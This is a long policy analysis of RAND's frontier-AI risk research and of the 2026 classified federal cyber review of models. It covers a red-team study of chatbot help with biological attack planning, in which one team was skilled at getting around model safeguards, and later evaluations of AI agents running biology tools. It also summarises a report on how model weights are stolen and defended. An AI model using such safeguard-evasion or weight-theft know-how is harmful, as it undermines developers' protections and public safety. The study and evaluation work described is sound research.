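RAND as a whole still gets most of its money from the government. RAND's *How We're Funded* lists revenue of $469.7 million for fiscal 2025, not counting subcontracts and research that RAND started itself. Federal agencies supplied about 71 percent, contributions and foundations together $91.4 million (about 19 percent), and companies less than 1 percent. These sums cover all of RAND's subjects, including schools and health care, so they don't show how much each funder spent on AI work.

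RAND's federal clients include several that might want a sensitive AI test, such as the National Security Agency, the Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office, and the Homeland Security office that counters weapons of mass destruction. RAND lists every client with at least $100,000 of active work, but doesn't say what the work was about, whether it was classified, or which AI models it involved. CAST also operates Canary, a risk evaluation and biosecurity project it shares with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The access RAND's testers get to a model before its release depends on their agreements with the developer, which the client list doesn't describe.

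### The 2024 test of attack planning

In 2023 many people in AI policy worried that chatbots would help terrorists plan a biological attack, but most of the evidence was alarming answers people had coaxed from models. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, asked whether people with a chatbot would write a better plan than people who had only the internet.

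They recruited 45 researchers to play the attackers, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and divided them into 15 cells of three. The main experiment used 12 of these, called "red" cells, with three cells for each of four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, another also had a model called LLM A, and the third had the internet and LLM B. The cells were assigned at random. A typical cell was supposed to include a strategist, someone with a background in biology and someone used to working with language models. The cells had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan.

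Eight experts then graded the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four judged whether the biology was feasible and four judged the operation. They first scored the plans separately, then met for two days. At the meeting, the experts with the lowest and highest scores for each plan explained their reasons, and everyone scored it again.

A plan's overall viability was the geometric mean of its two scores, which is the square root of their product. This gives a plan that is strong on one score and weak on the other a lower result than an ordinary average would. One cell with LLM A scored 4.50 for its operation but only 1.25 for biology, so its viability score was √(4.50 × 1.25), or 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88.

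| Red cells | Average viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 3.52 | | |
| Internet and LLM A | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and LLM B | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Both LLM groups together | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the models had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if its p-value is below 0.05, and these are all well above that. No plan from any cell reached the "satisfactory" part of the scale.

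With only 12 cells, though, the experiment could have missed a real effect. Mouton and colleagues report a t-value (the difference divided by its standard error) of −0.49 for the combined difference, which implies a standard error of about 0.45 points. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8, which would be worth knowing about on a scale of 9.

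The makeup of a cell seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. Three extra cells worked on one of the scenarios with a model. Two of them had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last of all 15. The third cell, whose members were skilled at getting around a model's safeguards, got the highest score, 5.24, but the chat logs and interviews showed that they owed it mostly to careful reading of academic papers. They also started late and skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

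The safeguards probably affected the result too. LLM A refused so many questions that its users went back to searching the web, while users of LLM B lost time checking its answers. The experiment measured two models from the summer of 2023 with their refusals in place. Mouton and colleagues concluded that such models could not usefully assist with attack planning, but they had not measured how far short the models fell, and they advised watching later models.

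They used no classified information or security clearances. The work was still restricted because participants worked on a protected network, AI companies arranged "secure access" to the models, and RAND did not publish details that could help an attacker. RAND also withheld the names of the two models, so outsiders cannot repeat the test on them.

### A more worried view in 2025 and 2026

On December 31, 2025, RAND published nearly the opposite conclusion in a series for expert perspectives. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that models already on the market could guide a motivated person toward a biological weapon. They had posted a first version in June.

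Brent and McKelvey mainly challenged the idea of *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people pick up through lab work and can't easily write down. If biology depends heavily on tacit knowledge, a chatbot that only supplies words is not very dangerous. They thought that safety assessments had relied too much on this idea. They cited a Norwegian extremist who had managed difficult chemistry in preparing a bomb, and past efforts to write down laboratory procedures in full. They then talked with three 2024 models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on a demanding task with a known virus.

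This doesn't refute the 2024 experiment, because Mouton and colleagues tested whether a model added anything to what the internet already offered, while Brent and McKelvey assessed whether its guidance was right. A model that correctly repeats a published procedure looks harmless on the first question and worrying on the second. Which question matters more depends on how hard it is for an amateur to find the procedure, understand it and fix mistakes along the way, and conversations led by experts are weak evidence about that.

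A test with people in a laboratory would be better evidence. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) describes something closer to this, which Los Alamos National Laboratory, an Energy Department FFRDC, began in July 2024. Los Alamos researchers assessed how well OpenAI's GPT-4o could help people with standard experimental tasks, such as keeping cells alive. RAND staff helped write the article, but Los Alamos ran the tests.

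RAND also worked on making such tests cheaper. Experts are slow and expensive graders, so Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, tried having software grade the models' instructions for common laboratory procedures. They found that a model could give relevant steps, but wanted to check the grader more rigorously before relying on it.

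*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven frontier models as agents, which can browse the web and run software, whereas the 2023 models could only chat. Programs for designing and analyzing proteins normally take an expert to run, and the study examined whether an agent could run them for a non-expert.

In the first part, the agents had to choose a suitable program for a job. Many scored around 80 percent when the question only described a function, such as designing a protein. All seven did worse when the same kind of choice was part of a realistic project. Refusals explain some of that drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse.

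In the second part, the agents had to operate two published programs. They could do it, but most couldn't do it every time, often because they mishandled data or made other mistakes when working alone. The researchers also varied how much biology the instructions contained, to imitate users with more or less knowledge. More detail helped on some tasks, but many models did worse with it on one task. An expert user might therefore not know in advance what to tell the agent.

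Models whose weights are secret frequently refused tasks, especially those involving viral proteins. The refusals are a good sign for the safeguards, but they prevent testers from measuring what the models can do. A tester with access to a version without safeguards could measure this, and a developer is more likely to give that access to a few trusted testers than to the public.

RAND's view changed partly because its questions changed. Lee and colleagues had no comparison group of people working without a model, so their results can't be compared with the 0.22-point difference from 2024. They claim only that agents can manage many of the first steps and that more targeted tests are worth doing. The evidence for a real change is stronger in cybersecurity, where RAND's 2026 study of novices found a large effect that an earlier study had not.

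### The report on protecting model weights

RAND's most widely used work on frontier AI is a security report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), not a test of a model. It sets out how a developer could stop someone from stealing a model's weights. A thief with the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions, and without paying for its training.

The researchers, from the Meselson Center and the security company Pattern Labs, interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They used the interviews and published cases to compile a list of 38 ways to steal model weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and military takeover. They also defined five classes of attacker by money, skill and infrastructure, and asked the experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each method was for each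 class.

These scores determined most of the defenses at each level. If the experts gave a method 1 for every attacker up to organized criminals but 3 for a leading intelligence agency, the countermeasure would go in level 4, the lowest level that has to stop an attacker capable of using the method. Each level also includes all the defenses from the levels below it.

| Security level | Attackers that the system can probably stop |
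|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders, such as disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking organizations |
| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable state organizations |

One measure at level 4 is special hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the model's weights. Because the weights are so large, the limit gives defenders time to notice if someone is copying them out. At 1 megabyte per second, for example, copying 2 terabytes of weights would take about 23 days.

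The levels also apply to outside testers, because RAND considered the case where a separate organization runs a model on its own machines. A center that accepted a developer's weights for testing would be another place where they could be stolen. Level 3 includes the government's standard for protecting CUI on contractors' systems as one of dozens of measures, so approval for CUI, which MITRE's supercomputer has, would not be enough to show that a facility meets level 3.

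The scores are approximate. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND calls the published figures a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion. The experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers, who matter most for levels 4 and 5. RAND also wrote that the levels were not a complete standard or a compliance regime.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have started turning RAND's security levels into a standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is their first draft of requirements for level 5. They work for a nonprofit task force that wants AI companies to have the option of reaching that level by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time and up to $1 billion. Their design cuts the developer's network off from all outside networks and follows the building rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence.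 They doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help.

Google DeepMind also uses RAND's security levels. Version 3.1 of its safety framework adopts a "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside newsletter's summary. This is RAND's level 2 plus protection against insiders and well-funded non-state groups, which covers much of RAND's level 3.

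This uptake shows that the levels are a useful common vocabulary, but it is weaker evidence that they are right, partly because some of the same people were involved in both the original report and later work. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, who had also advised RAND on the original report. A company can also cite a level without letting anyone check whether it has reached that level.

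RAND has since extended the scheme to the know-how behind the models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) list 44 ways a developer could lose a new training technique in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. Limiting data transfer speeds does little to protect a technique, because an engineer can give away the main idea in a conversation. They recommend dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it. They expect the scheme's two highest levels to disrupt daily research, and think these levels may need government support.

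### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's money

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. It gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 and, according to its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, another $10.5 million that October. It later added $2.5 million for policy training and research and $6 million for the Technology and Security Policy Center. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend all $24.5 million. He had earlier worked at IARPA, the agency behind TrojAI, and in the White House.

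An executive order on AI that President Biden signed on October 30, 2023 required developers of the most advanced systems to test whether those systems could help produce biological or nuclear weapons, and to report the results to the government. (President Trump revoked the order in 2025.) In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft parts of the order in the same year that Open Philanthropy's money arrived. That month, the leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about its planned awards for AI safety research, raising concerns about how it would choose the recipients and about the quality of research in the field.

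Critics argue that RAND's funding influenced which risks it studied, and their argument doesn't depend on anyone there having faked a result. Open Philanthropy gave the money as part of its program on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", and a think tank with money for one kind of risk will study that kind more than others. Officials then turn to its experts for advice. In the critics' view, this put distant catastrophes ahead of harms that AI was already causing, and rules built around catastrophe could favor large developers that can afford to comply.

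RAND answers that it discloses who pays, puts its reports through peer review, and gives clients and donors "no influence over research findings or recommendations". The 2024 biological study supports this to some extent. Donors worried about catastrophe had helped make RAND's work on the subject possible, yet the researchers reported that the models made no measurable difference. They even cited a similar observation by a critic from Politico's coverage, Deborah Raji of Berkeley, who had said that such information was easy to find on Google.

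Disclosure has improved since then, though unevenly.

| Study | RAND unit | Who paid, according to the study |
|---|---|---|
| Attack planning, Mouton and colleagues | Overseen by the head of the Technology and Security Policy Center | Gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations; no names |
| Model weights, RAND | Meselson Center | Gifts from RAND supporters; no names |
| Biological tools, Lee and colleagues | CAST | Income from operations, gifts and grants; names Coefficient Giving, Jaan Tallinn, the Pew Charitable Trusts and others |
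| Algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | CAST | Income from operations, gifts and grants; refers readers to a list of donors |

None of the four studies credits an FFRDC. Both 2024 reports acknowledge donor funding without naming the donors, although the dispute at the time was about which donors had paid. The 2026 biology study does name Tallinn, another early investor in Anthropic, and that tie may matter to readers because the study is about frontier models.

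RAND also separates its government-funded and donor-funded work more clearly in its accounts than in its staffing. Managers from the division that runs the National Defense Research Institute reviewed the donor-funded biological study and oversaw its quality checks. The acknowledgments in the model weights report list Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, among the people who contributed to its "editing, reviewing, and strategic thinking". That doesn't show that he changed a finding, but most readers would expect less contact from the phrase "no influence".

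Donors' influence over which subjects RAND studies is harder to defend than the findings. A donor who pays for a research fund on emerging technology can affect what Congress hears about without changing any conclusions. Agencies have the same power over an FFRDC, but they answer to Congress for how they use it.

RAND's list of clients for fiscal 2025 does not include NIST. The only Commerce Department agency on the list is the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

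## The classified review of frontier models and the proposal to use these centers

RAND's donor-funded teams can choose which frontier models to study, and they publish much of what they find, but the government's own review of these models is classified. President Trump ordered it on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws.

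The review covers only cyber ability, not the biological risks that RAND studied. None of the five organizations has a publicly known role in the review, but a proposal from October 2026 would involve three of them.

### What the order sets up

The order gave the Treasury, Homeland Security and Defense departments 60 days, until August 1, to design the review. Defense had to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), its code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, and Homeland Security through CISA, the cybersecurity agency that sponsors CERT/CC's vulnerability notes.

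The departments had to develop a "classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of a model's advanced cyber abilities, and set a threshold. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". For example, if the benchmark had 100 hacking tasks and the threshold were 60, a model that completed 65 would be covered. The real tasks and threshold are secret, and the scoring may be much more complex.

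They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the two sides choose together. A power company with early access could, for example, use the model to find and fix holes in its software before attackers get a similar tool. The public launch can come later. An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

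A separate clause rules out using this part of the order to create a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model.

The wording is less clear about who decides. After discussing the benchmark and the threshold, the order gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Read literally, "such a determination" means the choice of threshold. The order doesn't name anyone to decide whether a particular model reaches it, since a developer asks "the Federal Government". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* treats that as the NSA director's job too. This is probably how it works in practice, but the text would also allow a different arrangement.

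The order doesn't mention FFRDCs or UARCs and provides no new money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the matters the order leaves unclear include the roles of organizations doing technical work, such as developing the benchmark.

### From the order to December 2026

The White House announced that it had met the August 1 deadline but would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions* for the legal site Lawfare.

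In August, the White House told major developers that the program would leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a large gap because a developer can withdraw a model from its service but can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

On August 27, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models." He didn't name any companies or disclose whether any had handed over an unreleased model. Defense One points out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's service, running a copy inside the government, or testing it.

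The NSA reviews the models and also wants to use them. It was already testing Mythos on the defenses of US military networks and studying how well the model could find weaknesses in the networks of countries such as China and Russia. In a June 5 memorandum, the president told agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. The NSA could therefore learn about a powerful hacking tool while advising that others should wait for it.

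Observers disagree about how voluntary the review is in practice. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that once companies have seen what happens to one that displeases the government, a program is voluntary in name only.

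The export controls are imperfect evidence for this, because they came from a different legal power and the administration later lifted them. But a developer that has watched a competitor temporarily lose its product will find it hard to refuse a request. More recent reporting also supports Conner's view. The administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", according to VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (Axios, December 6). VandeHei compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime, but doesn't name the models or explain whether the decisions went through the August framework.

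According to the same article, at least three companies told the NSA and CAISI about their unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work. So the NSA is hearing about some unreleased work, regardless of the program's formal status.

### CAISI's agreements and its silence

CAISI, the small Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, was doing this work before the order. It is part of NIST, and the three departments only have to consult NIST's director. NIST has since renamed the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and news reports were using the new name by October 2026.

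On May 5, 2026, the office announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The announcement doesn't break that figure down by company or subject, so the figure is a better measure of the office's access to models than of how thoroughly it tested them.

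Still, CAISI had good access. Developers often gave it versions with fewer safeguards or none, which avoids the problem RAND's researchers had when models refused their biology tasks. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, and staff from other agencies can take part. In principle, the government already had much of what it needed for a classified review, though NIST now describes CAISI's job as leading unclassified evaluations while coordinating with defense and intelligence agencies.

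A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026) cites the article for reports that officials had directed the office to stop publishing its test findings. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote the letter on June 26 to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. He asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", arguing that its reports helped American companies avoid unsafe Chinese models and gave other researchers something to build on.

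The Associated Press reported in November that the office had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress had begun in August to ask why. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the office, according to the story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

NIST has still published some material. It lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that came out on June 16, a week after the Journal's report. By early December, NIST was also asking for comments on the office's draft guide to measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, and had published its advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing. Because these exceptions concern a foreign model and methods, the public seems to have lost access mainly to test results for American models, which the classified review is meant to cover.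 Companies never had a guarantee that results would be published or kept private. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency, so publication depended on what officials would allow.

The office has also had trouble keeping a leader. One director lasted only days in April. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director took over as acting head. The office gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In October the administration was planning to move three of the office's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a report by The Information that Reuters summarized in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*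 (2026). Some people hope the move will bring the office more money and attention, while others worry that officials will soften its findings to please the industry.

### The case for outside assessors

As of early December 2026, no FFRDC or UARC is publicly known to take part in the classified review. One may well be doing so under a classified contract that outsiders cannot see.

The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit policy group, wants to give the centers a formal role. Its proposal, written by Mingyan Liu, was published on October 9. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that no outsider can catch mistakes because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu writes that some FFRDCs already have the staff, secure facilities and working relationships with the agencies involved, and that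 they have no stake in the result because they don't rely on developers for money. She therefore recommends that the Defense Department designate qualified centers as third-party assessors, with cleared federal agencies keeping the final decision.

Liu names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute, and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), another nonprofit that runs FFRDCs. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. These criteria would help companies whether or not the government used the centers.

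The complaint about the NSA is mostly right. Although the three departments share the work on the benchmark and the director must consult others, everyone consulted works for the same president. The NSA's interest in using the models gives it another reason to want control.

It is less clear that an assessor would catch the mistakes. Suppose the test software for the invented benchmark of 100 tasks stops each attempt after ten minutes. A model completes 55 tasks, below the threshold of 60, but would have completed 70 with an hour for each. A center that reran the test would get 55 again, and would find the fault only if it were free to question the time limit.

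Liu's wording could cover both jobs. It describes the centers as assessors of "evaluation standards", but also places them between the developers and the agencies, assessing models. Checking the benchmark seems the better use of the centers, because one good audit could improve every later test, and a center could do it between releases without using any model's 30 days.

The point about secure facilities applies better to the centers' staff than to their computers. Testers can't type classified questions into a company's ordinary online service, because the company's systems would then hold classified information. Either the model has to go onto a classified network or the company has to provide a cleared system. If the model goes to a center, the center needs enough classified computing power to run it and enough security to protect its weights. The only approval MITRE has announced for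 its Sandbox is for controlled unclassified information. Lincoln has a powerful supercomputer and does classified work, but that doesn't mean it can run a company's frontier model on a classified system.

Moving the weights would also create the risk of theft that RAND considered. The center's staff could work on the NSA's machines instead. That would be safer and cheaper, but the NSA would control the equipment, the model and the test questions, and could limit what its own assessors saw.

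Liu is right that the centers don't rely on developers' money, but that doesn't mean they have no stake at all. MITRE has offered to test companies' AI products, and the Software Engineering Institute wrote its 2024 paper with OpenAI, one of the developers whose models it might assess. Neither would disqualify them, but the government would need a rule covering both the center and its operator, perhaps barring paid work for a developer for some years before and after an assessment.

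Liu models the final step on FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors test a service and federal agencies authorize it. FedRAMP is a good precedent for separating testing from deciding, but the cloud company normally hires and pays the assessor, so the program lacks the financial independence from developers that Liu wants.

### Independent of the developers, but not of the Defense Department

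The proposal's weakest step is treating the centers as independent because they are independent of developers. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors all four of the named centers, and the NSA itself sponsors IDA's. Liu counts these existing relationships as an advantage, and they do help with getting started. But the centers are supposed to catch the NSA's mistakes. A center that found one would have to tell the department that approves its work and supplies most of its money, in a classified report that outsiders might never read.

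Developers may also doubt whether the centers are neutral. In August 2026 the department was in a legal fight with Anthropic over limits the company had placed on military uses of its models. The department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a judge had temporarily blocked parts of that action. If a center sponsored by the department put an Anthropic model above the threshold, the company would have some reason to question the center's neutrality, even if the test was fair.

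There are two partial remedies. The center could send its full report to CISA and the National Cyber Director as well as the NSA, so that the agency under review couldn't shelve it unnoticed. Or the government could use an Energy Department laboratory such as Los Alamos, because that department has no direct part in the review. However, Los Alamos tested GPT-4o on biology, whereas the order is about hacking.

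Even without these changes, a second team of competent engineers would probably make the classified results more accurate. It would add much less to their credibility, Liu's other aim, because the public would have to trust one part of the Defense Department to correct another.

### Thirty days, and people who can do the tests

Liu accepts that an assessor would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centers already have contracts, staff and facilities. The contracts help because the department could approve a standing task in advance and avoid new paperwork for every model.

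The developer offers access for up to 30 days, and the assessor's time has to come out of that period unless it works alongside the NSA. If installing the model takes a week and the NSA needs two weeks for testing, a center that starts afterward has about nine days. That might be enough to rerun an automated benchmark, but not to run a study with people like RAND's attack-planning experiment, which gave teams seven weeks. The government could ask for more time, but developers would then have less reason to volunteer, and the trusted partners who are supposed to use the model for defense would have to wait longer for it.

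Staffing may be a harder limit. Congress caps staff time at defense centers, so a center that takes on frontier models may have to cut back on other work. The assessors would also need to already have the right skills, because 30 days is too short to learn them.

The public record on those skills is mixed. MITRE's OCCULT is the closest match, but its published results are for old models. Lincoln's open test software deals mainly with images. The Software Engineering Institute knows a lot about software flaws but has published less on measuring what models can do. IDA's center works on the mathematics of codes, which looks very useful now that companies are worried about AI and encryption. It is also the closest of these centers to the NSA, so choosing it for its expertise may mean giving up independence.

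VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team top models. That seems too strong, given CAISI's 40 evaluations, but CAISI is small and has been losing people. If VandeHei is roughly right, an outside assessor would need years of practice, and the NSA would have to provide much of it.

### A new center at the Commerce Department

In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the same policy group, the Federation of American Scientists, also proposes creating a center for this work. The Commerce Department would sponsor it as a new FFRDC called the National AI Laboratory. The laboratory would study how to measure AI models, test them for security problems, and help Commerce with technical standards and export controls. Congress's ban on new FFRDCs applies to the Defense Department, so Commerce could sponsor one.

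Pay is a large part of the case for using these centers. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the federal pay cap, and senior researchers earn at least five times as much. An FFRDC can pay more than an agency and offer researchers the freedom to publish, which many lack in industry, but it would still struggle to match the companies' pay.

| | Using existing defense centers | National AI Laboratory |
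|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Defense Department | Commerce Department |
| Main work | Assessment for the classified cyber review | Broad evaluation of models, standards and support for export policy |
| Time to start | Short, under existing contracts | About 12 to 18 months from the first formal notice |
| Size | Extra work for centers that already exist | Dozens of staff and a few tens of millions of dollars a year, or something closer to the Software Engineering Institute, with about 700 staff and $130 million |
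| Separate from the department that contains the NSA? | No | Yes |

The more the government relied on existing centers to evaluate frontier models, the harder it would be to argue for a new one, because Commerce must show that existing sources can't meet its need before it can create an FFRDC. The laboratory's supporters therefore argue that the Software Engineering Institute concentrates on defense and doesn't do the comprehensive evaluation of frontier models that NIST needs. Liu proposes the same institute as a qualified assessor. Both can be right, because a classified test of hacking ability is much narrower than a general evaluation of a model.

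A laboratory at Commerce could disagree with the NSA more easily, but it would face its own pressures. Its mission would include promoting American AI exports, and a bad test result could reduce a company's foreign sales. Most of its work would be unclassified, so some staff would need clearances to check the benchmark, and the NSA would still have to let them see it.

A new laboratory would also take a long time to set up. MITRE's cybersecurity center for NIST took 17 months from the first notice to the contract, and a new laboratory would have to hire most of its experts after that. The smaller version could begin sooner and test whether the idea works, but it couldn't cover everything on Commerce's list.

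Commerce would also have to show that the government has enough expertise to judge the laboratory's work. The proposal assigns that job to CAISI. CAISI would have trouble supervising a center several times its size because it has a budget of $10 million a year, an acting director and senior staff who may be leaving for the White House.

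## Why agencies use these centers for sensitive AI tests

Before creating a National AI Laboratory, the Commerce Department would have to explain why neither its own staff nor a company could do the work. The same question applies to the tests that agencies already send to MITRE, Lincoln Laboratory and the others. Supporters of the centers usually give a combination of six reasons, and the evidence from the five organizations' AI work is much stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

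### Access to secret and proprietary data

The federal rule entitles centers to more access than ordinary contractors get, and Lincoln has clearly benefited. Its software for imitating missile radar signals, for example, would have been hard to write without knowing what real signals look like.

The Applied Physics Laboratory's best-known AI tests did not need access to restricted material. TrojAI's models came from open material, so a company or an ordinary university department could have built them.

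Access is also less automatic than the rule implies. The Trade Secrets Act forbids officials from sharing a supplier's confidential data without permission. The Defense Department therefore used to have a center's researchers sign a nondisclosure agreement with each company whose data they needed, and some of its databases hold data from hundreds of companies. In December 2017 it began a three-year trial that let researchers skip the separate agreements. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed the trial in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (2020). By September 2019, six of the ten defense FFRDCs had enrolled 33 projects in total, 18 of them from RAND's National Defense Research Institute. MITRE's defense center and the Software Engineering Institute had one each, and Lincoln had none.

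Researchers told GAO that the trial made it feasible to use the data. But they withdrew 11 of the 33 projects after finding that they didn't need the data they had requested, so privileged access may matter less often than its supporters think.

For AI, the obstacle is greatest when many suppliers compete. Without an arrangement like the trial, a center comparing mine detectors from ten companies might need ten agreements. The obstacle is smaller for frontier models, because only a few developers make them and each has to agree to hand over its model for a voluntary review anyway.

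### No product to sell

Companies share secrets more readily with a tester that can't become a competitor. Some of the best evidence comes from the 1990s, when the contractor SAIC proposed merging with the Aerospace Corporation, which runs an Air Force FFRDC for space systems. Companies that had routinely shared proprietary information with Aerospace opposed the merger. Paul Kaminski, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, described the episode in a letter printed at the back of England's *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Federally Funded Research* (1997).

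The Software Engineering Institute's handling of security flaws fits this pattern. Its CERT Coordination Center sells no AI software, so when it published a warning about Hugging Face's library, the company could dispute the details but could not claim that the warning came from a commercial rival. MITRE fits the pattern less well because it has built its own aviation language model and offers to test companies' products, so it has more at stake than a center that only advises its sponsor.

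The Professional Services Council (PSC), a trade association for companies that sell services to the government, argues that companies can be neutral too. According to Gallo, it credits a 2009 law on weapons buying with producing a sizable number of systems engineering companies that are free of conflicts of interest. This is plausible for a company that only does testing, but such a company can change its business or owner, while an FFRDC has to stay free of conflicts to keep its status.

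In 2016, the Defense Business Board, a panel of business leaders and managers that advises the Pentagon, thought companies could provide most of the technical services once available only from federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). But it thought a center was often still a good choice for work that required deep experience, access to competing companies' confidential information or freedom from conflicts of interest.

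### Pay and hiring outside civil service limits

Centers can hire, fire and pay people more flexibly than agencies can, though the government still approves their salaries. For example, leaders of the Software Engineering Institute told auditors that defense projects had benefited from Carnegie Mellon's experts in fields such as AI, according to GAO's *Defense Laboratory Authorities* (2018). An agency would struggle to hire such people for a few months at a time.

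The university centers don't try to match company salaries. They told GAO that they attract scientists with the chance to do research at a prestigious university. This probably works better for radar than for frontier AI, where companies also do some of the most interesting research.

RAND's experience is weak evidence for the FFRDC model, because its main frontier AI team works outside its four FFRDCs. RAND can hire these researchers because it is a private nonprofit with donors. Federal pay limits also have not stopped CAISI's government staff from testing frontier models.

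### Contracts without competition

The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 generally requires open bidding, but an agency can skip it to keep up an essential research capability at an FFRDC. This exception probably helped the Defense Department set up CaTE, its project on operators' trust in AI, at the Software Engineering Institute in 2023. The institute was then partway through a ten-year defense contract worth about $1.7 billion, according to GAO, so the department didn't have to look for a new contractor.

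Critics have attacked this privilege more than any other. In 1997 a task force of the Defense Science Board, another Pentagon advisory panel, found that the centers did high-quality work but that much of it didn't require an FFRDC. England, who chaired the task force, wanted the department to limit each center to a short list of special projects, open everything else to bids, and close any center that became too small to survive. The board's 1995 report, *The Role of Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, had favored keeping the basic arrangement.

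Kaminski rejected the task force's findings, and the Air Force's leaders wanted to disband the group. Kaminski said it had misunderstood what the centers were for. The department, he said, used them not only for work that nobody else could do, but also because it valued their long relationships, their objectivity and their knowledge of its missions. He added that the centers the task force criticized got less than 3 percent of the department's spending on research, development and testing.

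The rule's wording supports Kaminski, since a center only has to meet a need more effectively than the alternatives. But England's task force pointed out that without bids, sponsors don't have good information for that comparison, such as what others could do or would charge. It also cited a 1994 inspector general's report, which found that sponsors justified giving work to centers partly on the grounds that it was quick and easy. Those reasons are understandable, but they don't show that a center would do the work better.

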